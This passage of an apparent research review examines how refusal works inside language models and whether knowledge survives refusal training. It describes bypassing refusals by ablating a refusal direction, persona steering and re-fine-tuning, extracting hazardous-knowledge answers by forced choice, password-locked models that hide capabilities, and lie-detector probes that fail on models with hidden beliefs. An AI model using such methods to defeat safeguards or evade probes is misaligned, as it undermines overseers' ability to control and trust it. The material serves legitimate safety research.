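The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. The model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests only weakly, and most clearly in the middle layers. The change that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer (cosine similarity at most 0.10), and its size grew from 2.2 in an early layer to 81.7 in a late one. This looks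 like a weak judgement of harmfulness followed by a much larger change that produces the refusal.

Near-perpendicular directions matter because of what ablation does to other readings. Let **h** be a direction of length one for harmfulness. After we ablate the refusal direction, the reading along **h** becomes

**h**·**x** − (**r**·**x**)(**h**·**r**)

If the two directions are perpendicular, **h**·**r** is 0 and the harmfulness reading doesn't change. If their similarity is 0.1 and the activation extends 10 units along **r**, the reading falls by 1. The same formula holds if **h** is a direction for truth, so adding or removing a refusal direction nearly perpendicular to it could have little effect on a truth probe at that layer. Later layers might still differ, because they compute from the altered activation. None of these experiments tested whether the model had the correct facts for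 the answer it was withholding.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model can also decline because it lacks the answer. If the same signal produced both this response and trained refusals, a model trained to refuse arithmetic might represent the answer to 17 × 6 as unknown. That would be closer to distorting what the model represents than to gating what it says.

*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) compared refusal of harmful requests with abstention on unanswerable questions in Llama-3.1-8B. One direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and another separated questions the model could not answer from those it could. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Ablating the first direction at its most effective setting reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. Abstention on unanswerable questions went from 82% to 88%, a difference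 that could be due to chance. Smaller checks on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B also found the two directions close to perpendicular.

Ablating the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left abstention in place. Ablating the abstention direction had only weak effects, so it couldn't show whether safety refusals would survive the loss of abstention. Still, the safety result makes it less likely that a model trained to refuse arithmetic on safety grounds does so by imitating ignorance.

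Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked whether a model's activations distinguish abstaining from being right, mainly comparing Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei fitted probes to the activation just before the first word of the answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probes had to outperform classifiers given only the question, since a question's date or topic often predicts whether a small model will get it right.

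The correctness probe beat the best question-only classifier on two sets of trivia questions. On PopQA, the margin was 24.9 percentage points in Llama and 4.4 in Qwen, and on TriviaQA it was 21.3 and 9.6. A probe that only detected upcoming refusals could produce such margins, because a refusal never counts as correct. When Kazei dropped the refusals to rule this out, Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. A separate probe for refusal beat its own baselines by 18.4 and 25.4 points. Llama therefore has separate readable signals for whether it will be right and whether it will abstain.

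In Qwen both signals were weak on these two sets. Its refusals were easier to predict on a benchmark that Kazei built, where every refusal concerned events after the model's training data ended, but the correctness signal there was barely better than a prediction from the question alone. Model size does not obviously explain the weak signals, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a PopQA margin of only 5.8 points. Kazei points to a possible explanation in Llama 3's post-training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. If that is the cause, training a model to abstain could make its internal record of what it knows easier to read. But the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by varying only that stage.

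Kazei also steered Qwen along its abstention direction, using 30 questions of each kind. On questions Qwen had been getting wrong, strong steering made at least 97% of replies open with hedging words such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals. Forcing replies to open with such words, without changing the activations, gave about the same result. On questions Qwen had been getting right, the strongest steering made every reply open with a hedge, but 53% still gave the correct fact. Steering away from abstention barely changed correct answers and turned most refusals into wrong answers.

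This is fairly literal gating, since the direction changed how a reply began much more than whether the fact was available. But removing the refusals revealed no hidden knowledge, because the model had probably never learned the answers to most of those questions. By contrast, a model may have learned the correct answer to a question it refuses for safety reasons. Kazei did not test whether the abstention direction is the same as the safety direction, and used only models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

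### Several refusal directions, one effect

If safety refusals and abstention have different directions, other kinds of refusal may too. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 categories of request in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories involved harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were too incomplete to answer, were beyond the model's abilities, or treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the harm categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

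Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. In Gemma, it raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on requests that warranted refusal and at least 93% on requests that did not. The other two models mostly followed the same pattern, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on them. The style of the refusal varied with the direction. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

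The directions differed more under ablation. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests, which agrees with Aaliyan's result. When Joad and colleagues tested the directions on a pool of refused requests, most directions from a single category removed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. A direction calculated from all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%.

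Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few active features from a large learned set. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one style or subject. On this account, the directions are different mixtures of features that all include the shared ones, and steering along any of them activates those shared features.

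Part of the similarity could come from how Joad and colleagues calculated the directions. For ten of the 11 categories, they subtracted the average activation for the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose **a** and **b** are the averages for two unrelated categories and **c** is the harmless average, all perpendicular and of length one. Then **a** − **c** and **b** − **c** have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2. A value around 0.5 therefore needn't indicate a shared refusal mechanism. Steering along either difference would also push the model's activations away from **c**, the average for requests it normally answers, which might explain some of the common effect. The features shared across categories are better evidence for a common core, although they could examine these only in the Gemma and Llama models.

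If many internal causes lead to nearly the same output, a refusal is even weaker evidence of what the model represents. The arithmetic model might refuse because it represents 17 × 6 as dangerous, as incomplete or as beyond its abilities, and all of these could activate the same core refusal signal. Even if a single direction controls refusal, the model may not make the same judgement each time it refuses.

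### Refusal also depends on persona

Whether the refusal signal reaches the output also depends on other parts of the computation. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona. On 313 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. The cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the steering did not work simply by subtracting the refusal direction.

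Adding the refusal direction back early in the computation failed to restore refusals, whereas adding it late partly restored them in Llama. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal under the compliant persona, but that the persona blocks its expression at a late stage. They also found that removing the persona direction from the activations returned Llama's refusal rate to 97%, while removing a random direction had no such effect. However, they removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which mostly undoes the steering. Removing it slightly later brought the refusal rate back to 86%, which is better evidence for a late block.

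Under the steering that reduced refusals, 42% of Llama's outputs complied with the request and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Some of the drop in refusals therefore came from damage to the model's output, which the refusal rate alone would not reveal. Zhong and Li also did not measure the model's representation of harmfulness at the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found it most clearly, so their experiment does not show whether the model still represented the requests as harmful when it complied.

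## Is the knowledge behind a refusal still there and still accurate?

Steering and ablation show what makes a model refuse, but not whether it could have answered correctly. To test that, researchers need questions with checkable answers and a measure of how well the model answered them before it learned to refuse. Real harmful requests rarely meet either condition. Judging whether weapon instructions would work takes rare expertise, and outside researchers usually lack a version of the model without refusal training.

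### Models trained to refuse mathematics

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by teaching models to refuse harmless subjects. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on questions about mathematics or biology, each paired with a refusal. Before this training, the larger model solved 93.9% of grade-school maths problems. After one pass through 8,790 maths examples, it refused 95.5% of such problems. This is very close to the hypothetical arithmetic model, but it also includes a score from before the model learned to refuse.

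The team then fine-tuned the refusing models again, this time on ordinary question-and-answer pairs from the refused subject, and measured how much accuracy had gone missing:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Here "before" means before refusal training, and "after" means once the refusals have been bypassed. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems before refusal training and 87% after the second round of fine-tuning. The loss is 3/90, or about 3%. If it solved only 9% afterwards, the loss would be 90%.

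The "after" figure counts only the problems the model answers, so leftover refusals do not count as mistakes and an incomplete bypass does not look like lost knowledge. This can also hide a real loss, because a model that answered only the easiest half of the problems might score well even if it could no longer solve the rest.

Retraining restored most of the original accuracy in both subjects. Refusal training seemed to do little damage in other subjects. After learning to refuse maths, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, compared with 83.6% before. After learning to refuse biology, it scored 87.0% on easy competition maths, compared with 88.5%. Nikolić and colleagues found neither difference significant. Other training recipes can do more harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tuning models on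 safety refusals before knowledge refusals reduced their correct answers and substantially reduced their general capability.

Some other ways of bypassing the refusals cut accuracy by more than 90%. Nikolić and colleagues attribute these losses to the bypass methods, because no method could have recovered the model's ability if refusal training had destroyed it. They also tested a version in which the model refused because of a standing instruction, with no change to its weights. Accuracy still fell by up to 91% under some methods, which is more direct evidence because training can't have caused that loss.

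Bypassing refusals also reduces some models' performance more than others'. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the average loss across 28 methods was 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, but 7.7% in the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. They used harmless biology questions, so these losses measure interference from the methods, not knowledge missing behind a refusal. If a model answers wrongly after someone bypasses its refusals, that is therefore poor evidence that refusal training damaged its knowledge.

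The safety training of a commercial model is much more complex than fine-tuning on a few thousand refusals. Nikolić and colleagues tested a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewriting school maths problems around harmful themes while keeping the numbers and logic the same. They used only problems that the model had solved when the story was about harmless fantasy subjects. The model refused 92.8% of the harmful versions. This shows that a model can refuse a problem while retaining the skill to solve it. But developers have every reason to preserve maths skills, which is not true of knowledge that appears only in harmful requests.

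### Could the retraining have taught the answers again?

One objection to the retraining result is that refusal training may have damaged the model's ability to do maths, and the thousands of solved problems may then have repaired it. Testing the model on new problems doesn't rule this out, because practice on some maths problems helps with others.

One way to address the objection is to measure how little retraining is enough. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice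 questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information. Training on one recognisable group of problems also restored performance on others.

One worked solution cannot teach a model mathematics, so in these cases the training must have uncovered an ability that was already there. However, Greenblatt and colleagues built their models to keep the ability. The models still had to compute good answers when given the password, just as the models in Mallen and colleagues' experiment did when a prompt named Alice. Refusal training has no such requirement. The experiment shows that brief retraining can uncover a hidden skill, but it does not show that refusal training hides skills without eroding them.

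It also shows that failed retraining is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. When the training examples were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, performance stayed below its original level however many examples Greenblatt and colleagues used.

A better test would retrain the model on some facts, then question it about others it could not infer from the first set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this for unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge. Refusal training, by contrast, aims to change the model's replies.

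Deeb and Roger set a strict standard for removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should contain no trace of which year was correct. Formally, let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) the weights after it. Removal requires

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it through retraining. They applied three unlearning methods, mainly to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and divided each set of target facts into five groups of 157 questions. They retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. One set concerned the years of major twentieth-century events, where knowing one date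 is little help with another.

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, its accuracy on the fifth group was at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Most of the information had therefore stayed in the weights, even though two of the unlearning methods had sharply lowered accuracy on the targeted questions.

Two further results make it unlikely that the retraining was just teaching the answers. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them in the same way. Its accuracy on the held-out people was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also fine-tuned a model on these birth years before applying the unlearning methods. For two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. So the test can give a low result, at least for facts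 that a model has learned late and perhaps superficially.

If training designed to remove facts leaves most of them recoverable, refusal training probably leaves at least as many recoverable. This inference goes from one kind of training to another, and the two partly overlap. The preference step of refusal training can lower the probability of a harmful reply, including the facts in it, and some unlearning methods work the same way. Applying Deeb and Roger's split to the models that Nikolić and colleagues trained to refuse biology questions would test the inference directly.

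### What missing knowledge looks like

Completely removing knowledge that a model has already learned seems to be difficult. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six unlearning methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model much more widely. Preventing the model from ever learning the material is more reliable.

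In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to exclude biology that could help in making weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which was between 8% and 10% of the documents. The resulting models scored poorly on questions about the excluded material but about as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data.

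O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models were substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. By contrast, they report that safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few dozen steps. They also quote Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities.

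The comparison helps answer the re-teaching objection. A model that lacks a body of knowledge takes a long time to acquire it, so a refusing model that regains its accuracy after modest retraining probably still had most of the knowledge. But the comparison is loose. The filtered models were much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which might learn new facts from fewer examples. School maths is also a general skill, and a model might repair a damaged skill faster than it would learn thousands of separate facts about biology.

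O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. A refusing model is in roughly the opposite position, since it appears to have the facts but does not use them in its reply.

### Forced choice on questions that models refuse

All these retraining experiments alter the model before testing it, whereas a forced-choice test does not change the model's weights. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used such a test on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The 3,668 questions came from a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, which Nikolić and colleagues also used for their biology questions.

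Each question has four possible answers. Epifantsev and colleagues first asked the questions without the options, ten times each to Llama and eight times each to Qwen. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. The team then restored the options and recorded which answer each model favoured. The models almost never refused when given the options, even on questions they usually refused without them.

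They divided Llama's questions into those it had never refused, those it had refused in up to half of its attempts, and those it had refused more often. Forced-choice accuracy was about the same in all three groups. In several subject areas, it was at least as high on the mostly refused questions as on those never refused. Llama could therefore pick the correct answer to many questions it usually declined to answer.

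The team also estimated what each layer would predict as the next token. In Llama, the probability of the correct option rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, and this rise looked the same for refused and never-refused questions. For questions asked in open form, the probability of a refusal's first word built up gradually from about layer 11. The model seems to retrieve the answer to a refused question in much the same way as any other, at least when it has options to choose from.

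The team also removed the refusal direction from Llama's activations. This made the model less likely to refuse open-form questions but left its forced-choice answers essentially unchanged, which suggests that the direction does not carry the answer. This is a weak test, however, because the direction was barely present in the forced-choice activations, so removing it would probably have changed little in any case. Their cosine similarity with the direction was only about 0.035, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the same questions in open form and 0.03 for harmless text.

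A larger problem is that the evidence includes no measurement from before refusal training. Suppose a base model answered 75% of the later-refused questions correctly and 65% of the others. If refusal training then lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points on the refused questions alone, both groups would score 65%, and it would look as if no knowledge had been lost. The comparison shows that a good deal of knowledge remains, but it can't show whether some was lost.

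Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. Guessing alone gives 25%, and Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered some multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. A model might recognise the right option but no longer be able to give the full explanation that an open question calls for, and the forced choice cannot detect that partial loss.

There is much less evidence for Qwen because it refused so rarely. The analysis of its activations included 40 refused questions that it answered correctly in the forced choice and 27 that it got wrong, an accuracy of about 60% with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate loss of knowledge. The check that removed the refusal direction also covered only Llama.

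### Reading the answer at the point of refusal

Researchers can also look at the answer a model was leaning towards when it refused. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, did this with questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They asked 26 models for answers on a numerical scale and compared each answer with the national average. Accuracy here means knowing what people in a country say, whatever the merits of their opinions.

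When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities it had given to the valid answers as its first token and rescaled them to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a refusal 95% probability, the answers 1, 2 and 3 1% each, and the answer 4 2%. After rescaling, the answers have 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, and their average is 2.8. The score is one minus the error divided by the scale's range. If the national average is 3.1, the error is 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.9.

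The 29 most sensitive questions covered topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance. On these questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 on average and freely given answers scored 0.690. The withheld answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 safety-trained models.

The difference is small, and the scoring method might account for some of it. A model that doesn't know the answer would spread its probability evenly, so its average would fall mid-scale and never be very far from the truth, whereas a model that puts its probability at one end can be completely wrong. Zahraei and colleagues argue against a general measurement error, noting that the difference did not appear for moderately sensitive questions. But when they widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the difference in average scores disappeared there too. They take this as a sign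 that the effect is limited to the topics that safety training targets most directly.

Their other results do not depend on that difference. In one 32-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo family, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7% over three stages of post-training. The accuracy score for the answers it still gave went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667. The remaining answers did not get worse overall as refusals nearly quadrupled, but the scores do not cover the questions the model had begun to refuse.

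Zahraei and colleagues varied the strength of the refusal direction while a model was replying. As they increased it, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they removed the direction, the model gave the answer that its probabilities had already favoured, as we should expect if refusal blocks an answer without changing it. That answer was not necessarily correct. On questions about gender equality, the models mostly answered without hesitation but inaccurately, so their errors there came from what they had learned, not from withholding what they knew.

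### Why developers test models that refuse less

If knowledge survives behind refusals, a model's refusal rate is a poor measure of what it could help someone do once the refusals fail. Suppose two models each refuse 98 out of 100 questions about dangerous biology, but if they didn't refuse, one could answer 90 correctly and the other only 20. Ordinary testing would make them look almost equally safe.

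Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. They warn that a developer who fails to bring out a dangerous capability during testing may underestimate it and release the model with inadequate precautions. According to their paper, major AI companies therefore plan to use fine-tuning in their evaluations, and outside testers have a harder task when they receive only models already trained to be harmless.

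Another option is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic used such a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a preliminary test of longer, multi-step tasks. Nikolić and colleagues have asked developers to give researchers access to models without refusal training, so they can measure how well a model performs on harmful tasks before anyone tries to bypass its refusals.

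Forced-choice tests are cheaper and can also detect hazardous knowledge in a model that refuses open questions. But as Epifantsev and colleagues point out, they don't measure whether the refusals work. A developer needs an open-ended test for that, and either score can change without the other changing.

A helpful-only version could also supply the missing "before" measurement for a large commercial model. But if the developer trains the two versions separately from a common starting point, any difference between them may come from other parts of the training. If the developer instead makes the helpful-only version by fine-tuning the released model, the extra training might restore knowledge that refusal training had weakened. The cleanest comparison would be to save a copy of the model just before refusal training begins, then give that copy and the later model the same forced-choice questions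 about subjects the later model refuses.

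## How is a model's internal assessment of truth read, and how far can the reading be trusted?

Forced-choice answers are still outputs, whereas a truth probe reads the activations before the model answers. How far we can trust the reading depends on what the probe learned from its examples, and at least one well-known probe learned something other than truth.

### Building a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a method that many later studies follow. They worked with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and wrote true and false statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Statements from one template share a form and a topic, so a probe can't use either to tell the true ones from the false. They also kept the statements simple and uncontroversial, because a probe can't detect a fact that the model never learned.

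The next step is to choose which activations to read. Marks and Tegmark prompted the model to label a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, as "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Replacing activations at the city's name had a large effect, as expected. So did replacing those at the statement's last word and full stop. The model has processed the whole claim by then, so these activations could hold an assessment of it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark read the layer 15 activation at the full stop.

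Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers. Two true statements about cities give (5, 5) and (3, 5), and two false ones give (3, 1) and (1, 1). The averages are (4, 5) for true and (2, 1) for false, so the difference is (2, 4). This is the estimated truth direction. The average of all four activations is (3, 3). A new statement with the activation (4, 4) differs from that average by (1, 1), and its score is 1 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 6. The score is positive, so the probe labels the statement true. In general,

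**θ** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻ and P(true) = σ(**θ**·(**x** − **m**))

where **μ**⁺ and **μ**⁻ are the averages for true and false statements, **m** is the overall average, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score of 0 into 50% and a score of 6 into 99.8%.

### Why the word "not" defeated an early probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network, or probe, on a language model's activations for statements labelled true or false. This method relies on the labels tracking truth and not something that merely accompanies it in the examples. Azaria and Mitchell's statements were all affirmative. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into them, the probe failed, and they concluded that it had learned a feature that matched truth only in its training data.

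Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure by splitting truth into two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

**a** ≈ **μ** + τ**t**_G + τ*p***t**_P

where **μ** is the average for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction **t**_G always points from false to true. The other, **t**_P, reverses when the statement contains "not".

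In the two-number example, **t**_G could be (1, 0) and **t**_P could be (0, 2). A true negated statement, such as "Paris is not in Japan", would then be at (3, 3) + (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (4, 1). The probe fitted on affirmative statements scores it 1 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −6 and wrongly labels it false. A false negated statement is at (2, 5), and the probe scores it +6 and wrongly labels it true. If we add both kinds of negated statement to the training data, the averages become (4, 3) for true and (2, 3) for false, so the direction becomes (2, 0). The same two statements then score +2 and −2, and the probe labels both correctly.

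Real activations behave much like this. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, the general direction ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time, with or without the word "not" in the statements. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-direction structure in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 chat models and in the Llama 3 base model. They found no sizeable third direction when they added German translations and sentences joined by "and" or "or", but they don't rule out finding one with other kinds of statement.

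### Searching without labels

Labels are a problem if people don't know the right answers, or if they hold the same misconceptions that the model learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for truth through its logical structure. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and paired it with each possible answer, "Yes" and "No". From each activation they subtracted the average for all texts with the same answer, so that the method couldn't simply detect which word came last. They then searched for a direction that assigns each version a probability of being true and minimises

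(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25.

On ten sets of questions, this method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This did not mislead most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

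The weakness is that properties other than truth satisfy the same logic. If most people would answer "Yes" to a question, they would not answer "No", so a direction for popular opinion could achieve as low a loss as a direction for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method's implicit assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between the "Yes" and "No" wording is removed. The search also can't determine which end of its direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate, which still requires labels.

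Bürger and colleagues compared the methods on the Llama 3 chat model, fitting all of them on simple factual statements. They then tested the methods on topics absent from the training data and on the model's own replies in role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent conceals termites from a buyer. One of the researchers sorted these replies by hand into 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths.

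| Method | Main assumption | Accuracy, new topics | Accuracy, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | The boundary that best separates the labelled examples also separates other statements | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | Other properties average out between the true and false examples | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Consistency search | No other prominent property is as consistent under negation | 84.8% | 73% |
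| General direction plus a correction for "not" | Truth varies along the same direction in affirmative and negated statements | 93.9% | 93.8% |

The method that did best on new topics lost more than 15 percentage points on role-play. A probe's high score on neatly formed statements is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on other kinds of text.

### What else might a probe detect?

A probe meant to detect truth might instead detect plausibility, since a statement like "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely. Negated statements help separate the two because they often reverse the relationship. Marks and Tegmark found that in their statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was 0.95 for affirmative statements and −0.89 for negated ones. They also fitted probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely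 or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on statement sets where true statements tended to be improbable, so plausibility alone can't explain the success of the truth probes.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a text predictor would compute truth. True statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, so tracking whether the text so far is accurate helps a model predict what follows. A one-layer toy model trained on such data memorised facts first and developed a direction separating true from false much later.

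This explanation also gives more reason to worry that the direction tracks common opinion rather than truth, because the statements that cluster together in documents are the ones their writers believed. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". Researchers could control for this by testing popular misconceptions that the model can correct when asked. This control is important for dangerous subjects, where pretraining text presumably contains plenty of folklore.

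A probe may also rely on features specific to one topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other topics, so it must have relied on features specific to cities. Testing on held-out topics exposes this problem, and training the probe on equal numbers of statements from many topics reduces it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a related doubt, arguing that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness.

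Probes have done poorly in recent tests where a model speaks in character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. A probe that separates honest conversations from role-play can look like a lie detector if all the falsehoods come from the role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues propose using training data in which truth varies independently of features such as role-play.

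*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors, two of which were activation probes. Across 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, after verifying those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Both probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, still did well, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that show up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Refusal training also changes a model's weights, so the trained models are a closer comparison for it than the prompted ones.

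### Does the model use what the probe detects?

As with the harmfulness signal, steering can test whether the model uses what a probe reads. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, using probes fitted on other subjects, and calculated

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Here D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and shifting raises D for the false statements to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that shifting makes the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

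In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 when added to make false statements look true, and 0.97 when subtracted to make true statements look false. Logistic regression on the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which direction the model uses. One reason for the gap may be that logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other properties, which helps it separate the examples but moves it away from the direction along which truth varies.

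A large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth, either. The direction fitted on likely and unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability nearly coincide in these Spanish statements, so steering along either direction may have much the same effect. A probe needs to pass both the accuracy tests on negated statements and the steering experiments, because they address separate objections.

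### When does a reading count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject some sceptics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict text. They say this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it achieves it. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced humans who track the truth in at least some domains. Whether a model also tracks the truth is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer may be no.

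The usual ways of measuring human belief don't transfer well. An economist can offer someone a dollar if a statement is true and see whether they take the bet, but a language model can't collect the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model. They give four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

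- Accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to be well informed.
- Coherence: it respects logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe met the first condition on its own kind of data but failed the second. The general direction that Bürger and colleagues found does well on the first three conditions for simple facts, and Marks and Tegmark's steering is evidence that models use a closely related direction. *The MASK Benchmark* checks whether a model's answers are coherent, and larger models passed this check more often.

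Uniformity across topics is the condition most in doubt for refusal training. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities, animals and Spanish words may not do so for toxicology. If it fails on toxicology after refusal training, the training might have damaged the model's assessment, or the direction might never have worked for that topic.

### A model that has the truth and states the falsehood

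A probe may show that an instruct model represents a fact correctly while its output contradicts it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about blaming this mismatch on post-training, or on refusal training in particular. The study tested Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English chat model, using 25 facts and five ways of working a falsehood about each into the prompt. None of the prompts asked for anything harmful.

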